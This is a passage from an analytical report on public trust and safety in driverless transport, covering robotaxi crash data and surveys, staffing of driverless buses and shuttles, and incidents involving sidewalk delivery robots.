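Of the six predictors, cost sensitivity had the largest coefficient (0.79), followed by intention to use (0.29). The other four (trust and policy support, performance, lifestyle, and education) had negative coefficients.

Cai and Wang conclude that economic benefits and personal readiness drive adoption, but their model only weakly supports this. They measure "cost sensitivity" mainly by asking whether people would keep riding often if fares matched or slightly exceeded a taxi's, yet people who say yes are insensitive to cost. The factor also rises when people think oversight is adequate, so it may measure confidence in the service more than a preference for low fares. Trust overlaps with intention, and a model that includes both can't easily separate them. The published standard errors and test statistics are also inconsistent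 with the coefficients, so it is unclear whether any effect is statistically significant.

Only 36% of respondents said they would keep using robotaxis often at taxi prices, and 34% said they would not. Many people in Wuhan were riding at a heavy discount, so Baidu's ridership there was a poor measure of trust.

### Riding without a driver, and fear of crime

A taxi driver can threaten a passenger or protect one, and a robotaxi has no driver to do either. One woman told Deng and He that arguments with tired or irritable drivers late at night could be intimidating, and that she felt safer without a driver. But if a stranger blocks the car or climbs in, there is no driver to get the passenger away or act as a witness.

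Yin, Cherchi and colleagues studied this fear in *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, with 509 people in Newcastle in 2022 and 544 in Toronto in 2023. Each person chose eight times between an automated taxi and an ordinary one, with different fares, waiting times, journey times and customer ratings. They also rated statements about whether the car might crash, whether they would be safe from assault and robbery, and whether they trusted the cars, the companies and the authorities.

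Perceived vehicle safety and perceived personal safety both raised trust, and trust made people more likely to choose the automated taxi. The effect on trust was 0.78 for vehicle safety and 0.30 for personal safety in Newcastle, and 0.89 and 0.40 in Toronto. Once the model included trust, neither kind of perceived safety had a separate effect on people's choices.

Fear of crime matters, though apparently less than fear of a crash. The evidence is fairly thin. Neither city had robotaxis, so people were imagining the ride. Two of the three statements about personal safety were about whether cameras and SOS buttons could guarantee it, which partly measures confidence in the equipment. When the researchers reversed the model, so that trust shaped the feeling of safety, the link with personal safety was no longer significant.

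In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their experience running safety programmes at Lyft to argue that protecting riders and preventing crashes are separate disciplines. Uber and Lyft have published counts of sexual assaults on their rides. A robotaxi company could publish counts of assaults and of incidents in which people outside the car trap or threaten passengers.

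### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company compares their crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (3 instead of about 58), 82% fewer that injured anyone, and 82% fewer in which any airbag went off. For a passenger, the most relevant measure is probably how often an airbag goes off in the Waymo itself. This happened about once every 20 million miles, 95% less often than in human-driven cars.

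The reductions in injury crashes vary a lot by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a vehicle alongside | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
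| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the total, and other drivers seem to cause most of them. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, but that other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance. The smaller reduction might also reflect how badly people follow other cars, or Waymo's cars might stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it. The crash counts don't show which explanation is right.

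Waymo's own staff analysed its safety record, which long bothered sceptics. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender who conceded that outside analysis would be more credible, but pointed out that anyone could use the data. IIHS has since done its own analysis, in which researchers read companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

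Despite the agreement, there is a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. IIHS used police reports from the whole urbanised area and did not adjust for busy districts and unreported crashes, as Waymo did. A city official deciding about downtown streets needs a benchmark for those streets, so Waymo's approach is more relevant, but it would be better if the city or a university did the calculation.

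Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody aboard. Of the crashes involving these empty cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was riding. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but the IIHS researchers add that the benefit of empty cars could shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the roads.

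There is no comparable record for other operators. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company in the federal crash data that volunteers its driverless mileage. Apollo Go had given 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He, but a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of rides alone. Even the independent check of Waymo stops at the end of 2024. The fleet has since grown so fast that it drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026 alone, judging by the total of just over 220 million that Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March.

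### What the critics dispute

Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Philip Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about deaths, and that Waymo would need a billion miles. For the same reason, Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for fatal crashes.

The IIHS figures allow a rough check. Human drivers in the study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million. Waymo had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well by luck about 15% of the time, and Koopman would be right. If none was fatal, such a fleet would do that well only about once in 400 times. Waymo could easily settle this by publishing how many of the three crashes were fatal.

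Impact NYC, a New York group, claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim is wrong. It is at least very hard to reconcile with Waymo's record of about one such crash every 90 million miles. For it to be true, New York's drivers would have to be nearly 20 times safer than average human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates, unless the group counted serious crashes differently.

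### Cruise's account of its crash

Cruise might have survived the October 2023 crash in San Francisco, because another driver caused the first impact. But the company's early accounts left out that its robotaxi had then dragged the pedestrian. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the whole video, but Cruise disputed this. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

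The omission did so much damage because only the company had the full recordings. Regulators can't inspect most crashes themselves, and even the IIHS researchers had to rely on the companies' written accounts. Nearly all of these had passages blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely. If a company hides one dragging, people have reason to doubt its other reports, including the favourable ones.

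### Passing stopped school buses

On several occasions in 2025, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October, and Waymo recalled its software in December. Passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, so Waymo's average crash rate could have kept improving while this was happening.

Koopman expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because statistics on net safety will take years and society won't wait. He has a point, since one incident can reveal more about robotaxis than about human drivers. If a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus, every car running the same software probably has the same fault until the company fixes it, while a human driver's mistake is evidence about only that driver.

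But judging only by incidents could keep out cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety officials, complained that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting how many people human drivers kill. It seems sensible to use crash rates to decide whether a service may run, and incidents to decide what the company must fix and where its cars may go in the meantime. For example, a city could ask companies to keep robotaxis away from school streets when buses are loading.

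The remote staff need scrutiny too, because one of them gave the car wrong information in one of the school bus cases. In a separate case, the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

### Police and fire crews

A firefighter who needs a car out of the way normally shouts at the driver. With a robotaxi, the firefighter has to reach someone who can move it. That was hard during the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when even emergency dispatchers waited on hold. The city's firefighters had been complaining since 2023 about robotaxis that blocked engines or drove into emergency scenes. Police officers directing traffic face a similar problem, as when a Waymo tried to pass them on Highway 280.

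A California law that took effect in July 2026 deals with much of this. Companies must keep an emergency phone line open and fit the cars with a two-way voice link, so an officer beside a car can talk to a person. Emergency officials can also mark an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police can send the company a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket.

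The two-minute rule could still fail in a large emergency. The company may send the instruction on time, but a car that is stuck behind others or has lost its connection can't follow it, so crews also need to know how to disable a car and move it by hand.

### What a robotaxi company should do

| Measure | Evidence that it works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish crashes and miles, by month and city | Strong for checking safety, since IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo | Whether passengers' trust responds to it |
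| Report incidents fully and promptly | One company's collapse after it didn't | Whether frankness protects a company after a bad crash |
| Give passengers a person to call and a button to stop the car | Interviews, one frightening ride and surveys of imagined trips | Any trial with real passengers |
| Agree procedures with police and fire crews | Failures where procedures broke down | Tests of whether a given procedure works |

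Published crash data is the best supported of these, but it is mostly useful to cities and researchers. Deng and He's interviewees said they trusted the service because of their own rides, the absence of bad news, the gradual rollout and their belief that the government wouldn't allow an unsafe service. If they are typical, most passengers will never read a crash table, and their trust will be only as well founded as their regulator's. IIHS wants federal rules to require standard mileage reports from every company, which would let regulators assess the safety of services other than Waymo's.

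The missing evidence on emergencies would not be hard to collect. A city could switch off the traffic signals at a few junctions one night, block a street with a fire engine, and time how long each company takes to answer the phone and clear its cars. It could repeat the test with the cars' data connection turned off, and require satisfactory results before agreeing to let the service grow.

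## What replaces the driver's other duties on a driverless bus or shuttle?

A bus driver lowers the ramp, straps in wheelchairs, answers questions, breaks up arguments, calls ambulances and gets everyone off if there is a fire. An automated driving system only does the driving. A robotaxi company can leave much of the rest to its passengers, who ride alone or with people they know, but a bus carries strangers, some of whom can't manage without help.

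A driverless bus may therefore still carry a member of staff. In Stavanger, Norway's road authority cleared a Karsan bus to run without a safety driver from July 2026, after just over three years on the same route. According to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026), somebody still rides along to help passengers and deal with unexpected problems. Staff in a control centre also watch live camera pictures over 5G, and the bus needs their permission to change lanes or overtake. It therefore takes more staff time than an ordinary bus, which needs only a driver.

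### Duty by duty

| Driver's duty | What can replace it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people board | Attendant, automatic doors and ramp | Well with an attendant; a ramp alone is no help to someone who needs an arm to lean on |
| Securing a wheelchair | Attendant, or equipment the passenger can use alone | Unproven without staff |
| Answering questions | Screens, announcements, intercom | Well for routine questions |
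| Settling disputes | Attendant, cameras, intercom | Cameras can deter and record, but nobody can step in |
| Calling for help | Emergency button, control centre | Well, unless the link fails or staff are overloaded |
| Managing an evacuation | Attendant, door release, recorded instructions | Little evidence without staff |

The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026) lists automatic doors and destination displays among the systems that still have to be created. A driver who closes the doors also checks for a trapped coat or a running child, and often waits until an older passenger has sat down.

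An intercom is a reasonable way to call for help, because the person who answers can see where the vehicle is and send an ambulance. But it depends on the operator link and, as San Francisco's power cut showed, on staff having time to answer. A shuttle should therefore display its number and location so a passenger can phone the emergency services directly.

The driver's role in disputes is harder to judge, because drivers are not guards. The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU, 2026) says that most assaults on transit workers begin with fares or rule enforcement, and that workers are generally on their own. Free or automatic fares would remove one cause of trouble, but a driver may prevent trouble just by being there. An opinion piece in METRO Magazine argues that bullying and harassment among children would rise without an adult in charge. That is plausible, particularly on routes that serve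 schools, though the piece offers no measurements.

Evacuation is the duty with the least evidence on how to replace the driver. Passengers in a smoky cabin need to know how to open the doors and which side is safe, and a wheelchair user may need someone to carry them if the ramp has lost power. A recorded message can only explain how to open the doors.

Evidence from London suggests that companies have not thought enough about these duties. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), which is mainly about robotaxis, reports that the committee heard no convincing plans for helping passengers who face assault, coercion or a medical emergency. The vehicles on trial could not carry wheelchairs, and the companies proposed to run them with nobody aboard to help.

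### Why hard braking is a danger in itself

When a driverless vehicle's software is uncertain, the vehicle usually brakes. Braking protects people in front of the vehicle, but on a bus it can injure passengers, many of whom are standing or have no seat belt.

From 40 km/h, a gentle stop at 1.5 m/s² takes about 41 m and seven seconds once the brakes engage. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² takes about 10 m and less than two seconds.

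The floor slows with the bus, but a passenger's body keeps moving until something pushes back. Take somebody who faces forwards without holding on, with a centre of mass about 1 m above the floor and toes about 15 cm in front of it. They start to topple when the braking rate exceeds

a = g × 0.15 / 1 ≈ 1.5 m/s²

The gentle stop is therefore about the hardest that this passenger can withstand without stepping or holding on. In the emergency stop, a 70 kg passenger must resist 420 newtons, about the weight of 43 kg, perhaps with one hand on a pole. Sitting down helps only partly, because an unbelted passenger can slide off a smooth seat. Someone who slides 2 m with nothing to slow them hits the partition at about 18 km/h.

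A robotaxi can brake hard for a plastic bag with little risk to its belted passengers. A bus has to weigh the harm of hitting something against the harm of a passenger falling, so it needs better evidence before it brakes hard. It also needs to recognise obstacles from further away, because a gentle stop takes four times the distance of a hard one.

In February 2020 a passenger fell in this way in Columbus, Ohio. Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), the city programme's own account, describes a shuttle from the French company EasyMile that stopped suddenly while travelling at 7.1 mph. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. EasyMile traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, which broke one of the shuttle's conditions for continuing to move. The city had run 115 tests and exercises before the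 launch.

Five days later NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported. EasyMile called the emergency stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). People fall on trams too, but this shuttle reacted to its own steering, not to anything in its path. From 7.1 mph, a gentle stop takes 3.4 m and an emergency stop 0.8 m, so braking gently would have added about two and a half metres. It would make sense to keep full braking for obstacles and serious faults, and to stop gently for small discrepancies.

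In May 2020 NHTSA agreed to let service resume on condition that EasyMile fit seat belts, put up signs, play audio warnings about sudden stops, train and monitor the onboard staff, and give them another manual control. The company also loosened the rules that triggered needless stops, but Smart Columbus still warned passengers that the shuttle might stop unexpectedly. Seat belts suit a small shuttle where everyone sits and somebody checks that they wear them, but they don't protect passengers standing on a city bus.

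A safety record that counts only collisions can omit falls like this one. A transit agency should publish hard stops per thousand miles, along with falls and crashes, and compare these figures with those for its human-driven buses on the same route.

### Sharing a small cabin with strangers

If somebody becomes threatening on a full-sized bus, other people are usually around. A pooled shuttle may have six or nine seats, and late in the evening it may carry only two passengers, who did not choose to ride together.

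*Automated Mobility* (2026), a position paper from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), warns that some people, such as women or members of minority communities, may be reluctant to share driverless vehicles with strangers, particularly at night or in thinly populated areas. It cites no figures. The survey evidence is only suggestive. Batur and Pendyala's respondents were less comfortable sharing a driverless ride with strangers than riding alone, and the study of fear of crime in Newcastle and Toronto covered automated taxis, not shared cabins.

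A survey of Warsaw residents found women well represented among enthusiasts for driverless buses, and it cites a German study of more than 2,000 people in which women were more willing than men to use them. But these surveys measured general enthusiasm or intentions, and a woman who is keen on a driverless bus at noon may still avoid it at midnight.

Existing services that don't run late can't show what happens at night without staff on board. Jacksonville's shuttles in Florida, for example, ran only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., always with an attendant (News4JAX, 2026). To get that evidence, an agency would have to run the same evening route with an attendant on some nights and without one on others, and compare who travels and what they report.

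An emergency button that stops the vehicle at once may leave a passenger on an empty road with the person they are afraid of. A better response to a personal threat would be to open the intercom, alert the police and drive to the nearest busy or staffed stop. A passenger who smells smoke does need the vehicle to stop at once, so it should have either two buttons or a person who answers within seconds.

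UITP recommends that agencies involve women and other affected groups in service design and set procedures for sending staff to the vehicle. Whether sending staff is practical depends on distance. An agent driving at 20 mph covers about 3.3 miles in ten minutes. One agent stationed mid-route could reach any point on Jacksonville's 3.5-mile route in well under ten minutes. Covering the whole city, which is 747 square miles, would take at least 22 agents on duty, even if they could all drive in straight lines.

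### What riders think before and after a ride

*Emerging Passenger Archetypes* (2025) reports the late-2024 survey of 385 Warsaw residents, who rated nine statements about autonomous buses. A clustering method sorted the respondents into enthusiasts, sceptics and cautious optimists. Enthusiasts were mostly women under 45 with higher education, and sceptics were mostly men over 45.

The evidence for the three groups is weaker than it looks, because the researchers confirmed them by testing whether they differed on the nine statements, and the method forms groups so that they differ on those statements. Women also made up 54% of the whole sample, so a group that is mostly women is not very surprising. The link with trust in technology is better supported, because the researchers measured trust with separate questions. Sceptics trusted technology significantly less than the other two groups.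 Poland allowed autonomous vehicles only for research on test tracks, so few respondents can have ridden in one.

Two doctoral theses from Delft University of Technology included people who had ridden automated shuttles. Nordhoff (2020), in *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, studied riders in Berlin and in Trikala, Greece. They liked the idea of a shuttle from the station but were less positive about its speed and how it compared with existing transport. Age and gender predicted acceptance only weakly, unlike in Warsaw. In one of Nordhoff's models, the best predictor of wanting to use the shuttle was how enjoyable people found it. Many riders had idealised expectations of what the vehicle could do, a warning sign of overtrust.

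Nordhoff also ran a test ride with a hidden safety steward, so that people would experience the vehicle as unstaffed. Their sense of safety was related to the low speed, the emergency button, the controlled environment and sharing the ride with others, among other things.

Öztürker (2026), in *On the Bright Side of Vehicle Automation*, asked people in Helmond, in the Netherlands, to choose between hypothetical trips before and after a short ride on an automated minibus. The trips differed in features such as price, walking distance and waiting time. After the ride, people cared more about waiting and walking and less about cost, and they found on-demand service more attractive. Fixed-route service became more attractive only to those who had enjoyed the ride or valued supervision on board, so removing the attendant could lose some of these passengers.

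Elefteriadou and colleagues describe a shuttle that ran in downtown Gainesville, Florida, from February 2020 to September 2022. It was too slow for its street, and the pandemic kept passengers away. Even so, people surveyed before and after a ride were significantly more willing to use it afterwards, including older and disabled people.

This is fairly good evidence that a first ride improves attitudes, since the Helmond and Gainesville studies surveyed people before and after. It is weak evidence that riders will keep using the shuttles, because people who agree to try one may be unusually open to it, and some of their enjoyment comes from novelty.

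### Detroit and Jacksonville

Detroit's Accessibili-D shuttle, which served disabled residents and people over 62, gave more than 4,000 rides in a 12-month pilot, about 11 a day, and then closed. In *As Accessibili-D AV mobility shuttle nears end of successful 1-year trial*, the City of Detroit called the pilot highly successful and promised to explore a long-term service. UITP complains that short grants often end this way, leaving early users stranded. Accessibili-D's riders may have had few other ways to travel.

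Jacksonville's NAVI shuttles began running in June 2025 and had an attendant behind the wheel throughout their first year. METRO Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) reports that in that year they carried over 15,200 people and drove more than 61,000 miles in autonomous mode, with no safety incident caused by the driving system. That distance is only about 1% of the miles without an injury crash needed to show that the shuttles have fewer such crashes than human bus drivers.

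That comes to one passenger every four miles on a 3.5-mile route. Jacksonville Daily Record's *Autonomous NAVI transportation system could face dead end* reported an average of 76 passengers a day, compared with the 280 that the Jacksonville Transportation Authority projected by 2035. Action News Jax's *‘Ready to pull the plug’* (2026) reported that ridership in the first half of 2026 was about 15% lower than in the previous six months. Ridership should have grown if people had come to trust the shuttles and found them useful.

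The authority then announced that it would suspend the service. It faced a $39 million budget shortfall, closed its monorail temporarily and laid off nearly 200 people. In *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?*, Wilson (2026) quotes a local planner, Ennis Davis, who argues that the authority could have kept its core services running without the $65 million shuttle project. His argument is only partly fair, because most of the project's cost was a one-off, while the shortfall is in a yearly budget.

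Local journalists had also alleged in November 2025 that the authority paid employees to ride the shuttles for hours to raise the passenger count. The authority denied this and said the employees were ambassadors who helped riders get used to the service. By the end of September 2026, Florida's attorney general had subpoenaed the authority's financial documents, including statements on NAVI's ridership.

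People can trust a new vehicle partly because they trust the transit agency that runs it, which may be one reason Germans have told pollsters they are more open to driverless buses than to driverless taxis. In Jacksonville, people doubted the agency's integrity and its judgement about money. The shuttles' driving does not seem to have been the problem, and a better driving system would not have resolved either doubt.

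### What transit bodies and unions want

UITP, which represents more than 2,000 member companies in 100 countries, including operators and transport authorities, argued in May 2026 that Level 4 vehicles of every size should become part of public transport instead of competing with it. It wants accessibility requirements from the earliest design stage, long-term funding for large fleets instead of short pilots, and talks with workers about new jobs such as remote supervisor and field agent. It also claims that automation can free more staff to help passengers.

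UITP expects automation to cut operating costs and ease driver shortages. In *The useless bus*, an attack on driverless buses, the British transport writer Wolmar (2026) puts the cost of a driver on a bus that runs 12 hours a day at no more than about £75,000 a year, and doubts that this would pay for the sensors and the supervisors. If an attendant earns nearly as much as a driver, replacing the driver with an attendant saves little. An attendant doesn't need a bus licence, though, so an agency that can't find drivers might still run more buses.

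The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU) wants states to ban autonomous vehicles from public transit and school transport. Its report *Protecting the Public in a Developing Autonomous Vehicle Landscape* (2026) argues that governments should not force students and people without cars to ride in untested vehicles, and that workers on board help lost, older and disabled passengers and act in emergencies. The union also estimates that the Jacksonville shuttles cost about $370 per rider. If 280 people had ridden each day instead of 76, the same spending would still have come to about $100 per rider.

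The union's point about choice is a good one, because someone with no other way to get to work can't avoid a bus they distrust. But it is a stronger argument for high standards than for a ban, since a route that closes for lack of drivers leaves the same person with no bus.

In Columbus, the Transport Workers Union's contract lets it veto autonomous vehicles at the local transit agency, according to Axios' *Self-driving buses?* (2024). TWU (2026) adds that a licensed operator must be aboard and in charge at every level of automation. Passengers can therefore count on a member of staff being aboard, but evidence alone could not end the requirement without the union's agreement.

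TWU (2026) says that a bill in Congress, which it helped to draft, protects the jobs of bus operators and school bus drivers. The ATU objects that the bill requires a human operator on autonomous school buses but not on transit buses. Both unions could be right if the bill protects transit operators' jobs without requiring them to be on the bus.

### When an attendant should stay

Agencies should treat driving and looking after passengers as separate jobs, and remove the person doing each one only when something else does that job on that route. A good crash record is a reason to remove the safety driver, but not the attendant.

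| Service | Staffing | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| Short shuttle on a site with its own staff | Nobody aboard | Already reasonable if help arrives within minutes |
| Daytime shuttle, everyone seated and belted | Attendant at first, then agents along the route | Drills in which an agent reaches the vehicle quickly |
| City bus with standing passengers | Attendant | Hard stops and falls no more common than with human drivers |
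| Small pooled shuttle at night | Attendant | A trial in which women travel as much, and report as few incidents, without one |
| Service for disabled passengers or schoolchildren | Attendant | Equipment that passengers can use alone; for young children, probably nothing |

Zürich Airport fits the first row. It put two shuttles with no human monitor on its grounds in September 2026, according to *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle* (Borrás, 2026). Airports also have security and medical staff close by.

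The drills would be cheap. An agency could have one actor collapse, another start an argument and a wheelchair user try to leave through a blocked door, then time how long help takes to arrive.

An agency should also budget for attendants from the start, so that it never has to choose between breaking its promise of savings and running an unsafe service at night. Employees who ride as part of their job should not be counted as passengers, and a shuttle with someone behind the wheel should not be called "driverless".

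## Why do delivery vehicles depend on people who never ordered anything?

A delivery vehicle carries nobody, and whoever ordered the delivery is usually indoors, so almost all the physical danger falls on people nearby who, unlike passengers on a driverless bus, did not choose to use the vehicle. Operators still depend on these people. A sidewalk robot gets through a crowd only because pedestrians step around it, and a city can withdraw permission to operate if enough of them complain.

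On 26 October 2026 in Tallinn, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). A sidewalk robot is too light and slow to injure that many people by itself. The braking caused the harm, as it did on the Columbus shuttle, so a count of people hit by the robot would not include these injuries.

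Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before the police arrived. According to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, The Machine Record's entry in an online case database, Starship, which operated the robot for the delivery company Bolt, said its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Both accounts could be true. Starship blamed the error on the evening light, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, and it rerouted its robots away from the junction. A driver who caused such a crash would have to stay, so it would make sense to require a robot to wait nearby until the police release it.

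### What customers risk

A customer mostly risks a late or missing dinner. Coco and Serve run sidewalk delivery robots in Chicago. The city's 2025 records include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that people had apparently flipped over, one of them during a delivery, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. The customer can complain to the app or switch to another, but passers-by cannot.

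Research on acceptance of delivery robots has mostly studied customers. Yuen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer acceptance of autonomous delivery robots for last-mile delivery*, surveyed 500 people online in Singapore during the pandemic. They proposed that people accept a robot if they think it is valuable to them, partly because they then trust it more. Perceived value strongly affected acceptance. Perceived value itself depended on how useful and easy to use the robots seemed, and on how likely and how serious people thought catching Covid-19 would be, so part of the result is specific to the pandemic.

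The model's definition of trust is a bigger limitation. In the model, people trust a robot when the benefits of using it outweigh its costs and risks. Someone who ordered nothing gets almost no benefit, so by this reasoning they have hardly any grounds for trust. A survey of consumers also cannot show what these people think.

In a study at Northern Arizona University, where Starship had run robots since 2019, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) asked people how comfortable they would be if they had to dodge an oncoming robot (*Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*). Frequent customers tended to be more comfortable, and people who had already changed their path because of the robots were less so. Customers may get used to the robots, or relaxed people may order more. Either way, surveying only customers would probably overstate how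 comfortable the public is.

Newer field studies pay more attention to passers-by, but there are few of them. *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, a 2025 study, tested a robot with a peephole on a university campus. People who looked in could help the robot when it was uncertain. The study reports that helpers felt empowered and even grew fond of the robot. Most of them were students, and people who stop to look through a peephole are probably already curious about robots. Their affection is also weak evidence of how safely the robot drives. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of robots in crowded streets, notes that most earlier work relied on online surveys, YouTube videos and controlled experiments.

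### Blocked ramps and narrow paths

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a Starship robot on the kerb ramp on the far side. According to her account, which the National Center on Disability and Journalism published, the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending. She climbed the kerb beside the ramp. Girma (2020) quotes her as saying that doing this jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

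The university paused the tests the same day, according to *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (The Pitt News, 2019). The robots were due back that Friday, according to Martines in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*.

Here the robot created the danger by stopping, which is usually the safe choice for a slow robot. Suppose a robot 55 cm wide waits in the middle of a ramp 1.2 m wide. It leaves about 33 cm on either side. Even at the edge of the ramp, it leaves only 65 cm, which is about the width of a power wheelchair. A robot therefore has to wait off the ramp, and it should start to cross only if it can clear the far ramp without waiting there.

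Blind pedestrians face a different problem, because they may not know what is in their way. Girma, a deafblind lawyer, met a robot while walking with her guide dog, Mylo. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it didn't move, and Mylo sat down. Guide dogs learn to lead people around obstacles, but a robot can start moving just as the dog chooses a way past it.

Small children are at risk because their heads and chests are close to the height of many robots. In Swiss crash tests, a 60 kg robot hit a dummy the size of a small child. At 5.4 km/h there was no significant risk of serious injury to the head or chest, but at 11 km/h the chance of a serious chest injury was about one in three. Chicago's robots can go up to 5 mph (8 km/h), so a child walking towards one at 3 km/h could collide with it at a combined speed of 11 km/h. Even a gentle push can cause a serious head injury if the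 child falls and hits the ground.

Gehrke and colleagues also filmed ten busy paths at the university over five days in 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video. They found 201 encounters in which a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other, excluding people who had approached a robot on purpose. Researchers call the time between one leaving the spot and the other arriving the post-encroachment time, and a short one suggests a near miss. In 40 encounters it was 1.5 seconds or less, which they classed as dangerous, and 38 of those involved pedestrians. The more serious encounters clustered where paths were narrow or crossed each other.

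"Dangerous" is too strong for some of these encounters. The 1.5-second threshold comes from research on motor traffic, where a car at 50 km/h covers 21 m in that time. A robot at 4 mph covers less than 3 m, and people in a crowd constantly pass that close to each other. Twelve encounters had a gap of zero, but these include people who stepped over the robot as well as any collisions. The video is better evidence of inconvenience, because in many encounters somebody had to swerve, slow down or stop.

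### How many people do they hurt?

Nobody has a good count of safety incidents involving delivery robots. Coco and Serve reported only a handful in Chicago in 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles travelled on footpaths. In one, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025), a resident named Anthony Jonas stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. Government Technology describes what is probably the same accident. Serve said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him.

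One injury in 30,000 miles is about 33 per million miles, roughly five times the benchmark for human drivers on San Francisco streets. But with only one injury, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 190 per million miles. If the robots averaged 3 mph, that is one injury in about 10,000 hours on the footpath. At the San Francisco rate, a human driver averaging 15 mph would also have an injury crash about once in 10,000 hours, though car crashes can do far more harm.

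The companies' count probably misses many incidents. Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, started a petition to pause the robots and publish more safety data. He told ABC7 Chicago, in *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*, about reports of collisions with people, pets and cyclists. By May 2026 the petition had more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 incident reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). Nobody has checked most of these reports, many may describe a blocked path rather than an injury, and people who like the robots have no reason to fill in the form. Still, Chicago's permits require companies to report injuries, according to CBS News, so the official figures might leave out a person who had to step into the road.

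The Inquirer's story shows how hard it can be to report a collision with a delivery robot. In April 2026 an Avride robot weighing about 150 pounds (68 kg) bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind in Philadelphia and kept coming at her. She had only a scratch, but reporting the collision took about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber's support staff didn't seem to know the robots were in the city, and a state consumer office sent her to the parking authority, which doesn't regulate them. The robot carries a QR code and a phone number. Avride did report the collision to the state transport department, as the law requires, and this was the first official report of its kind in Pennsylvania.

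Courts may produce better records. An Arizona woman has sued a robot company, alleging that one of its machines repeatedly struck her, and a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue over another collision (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

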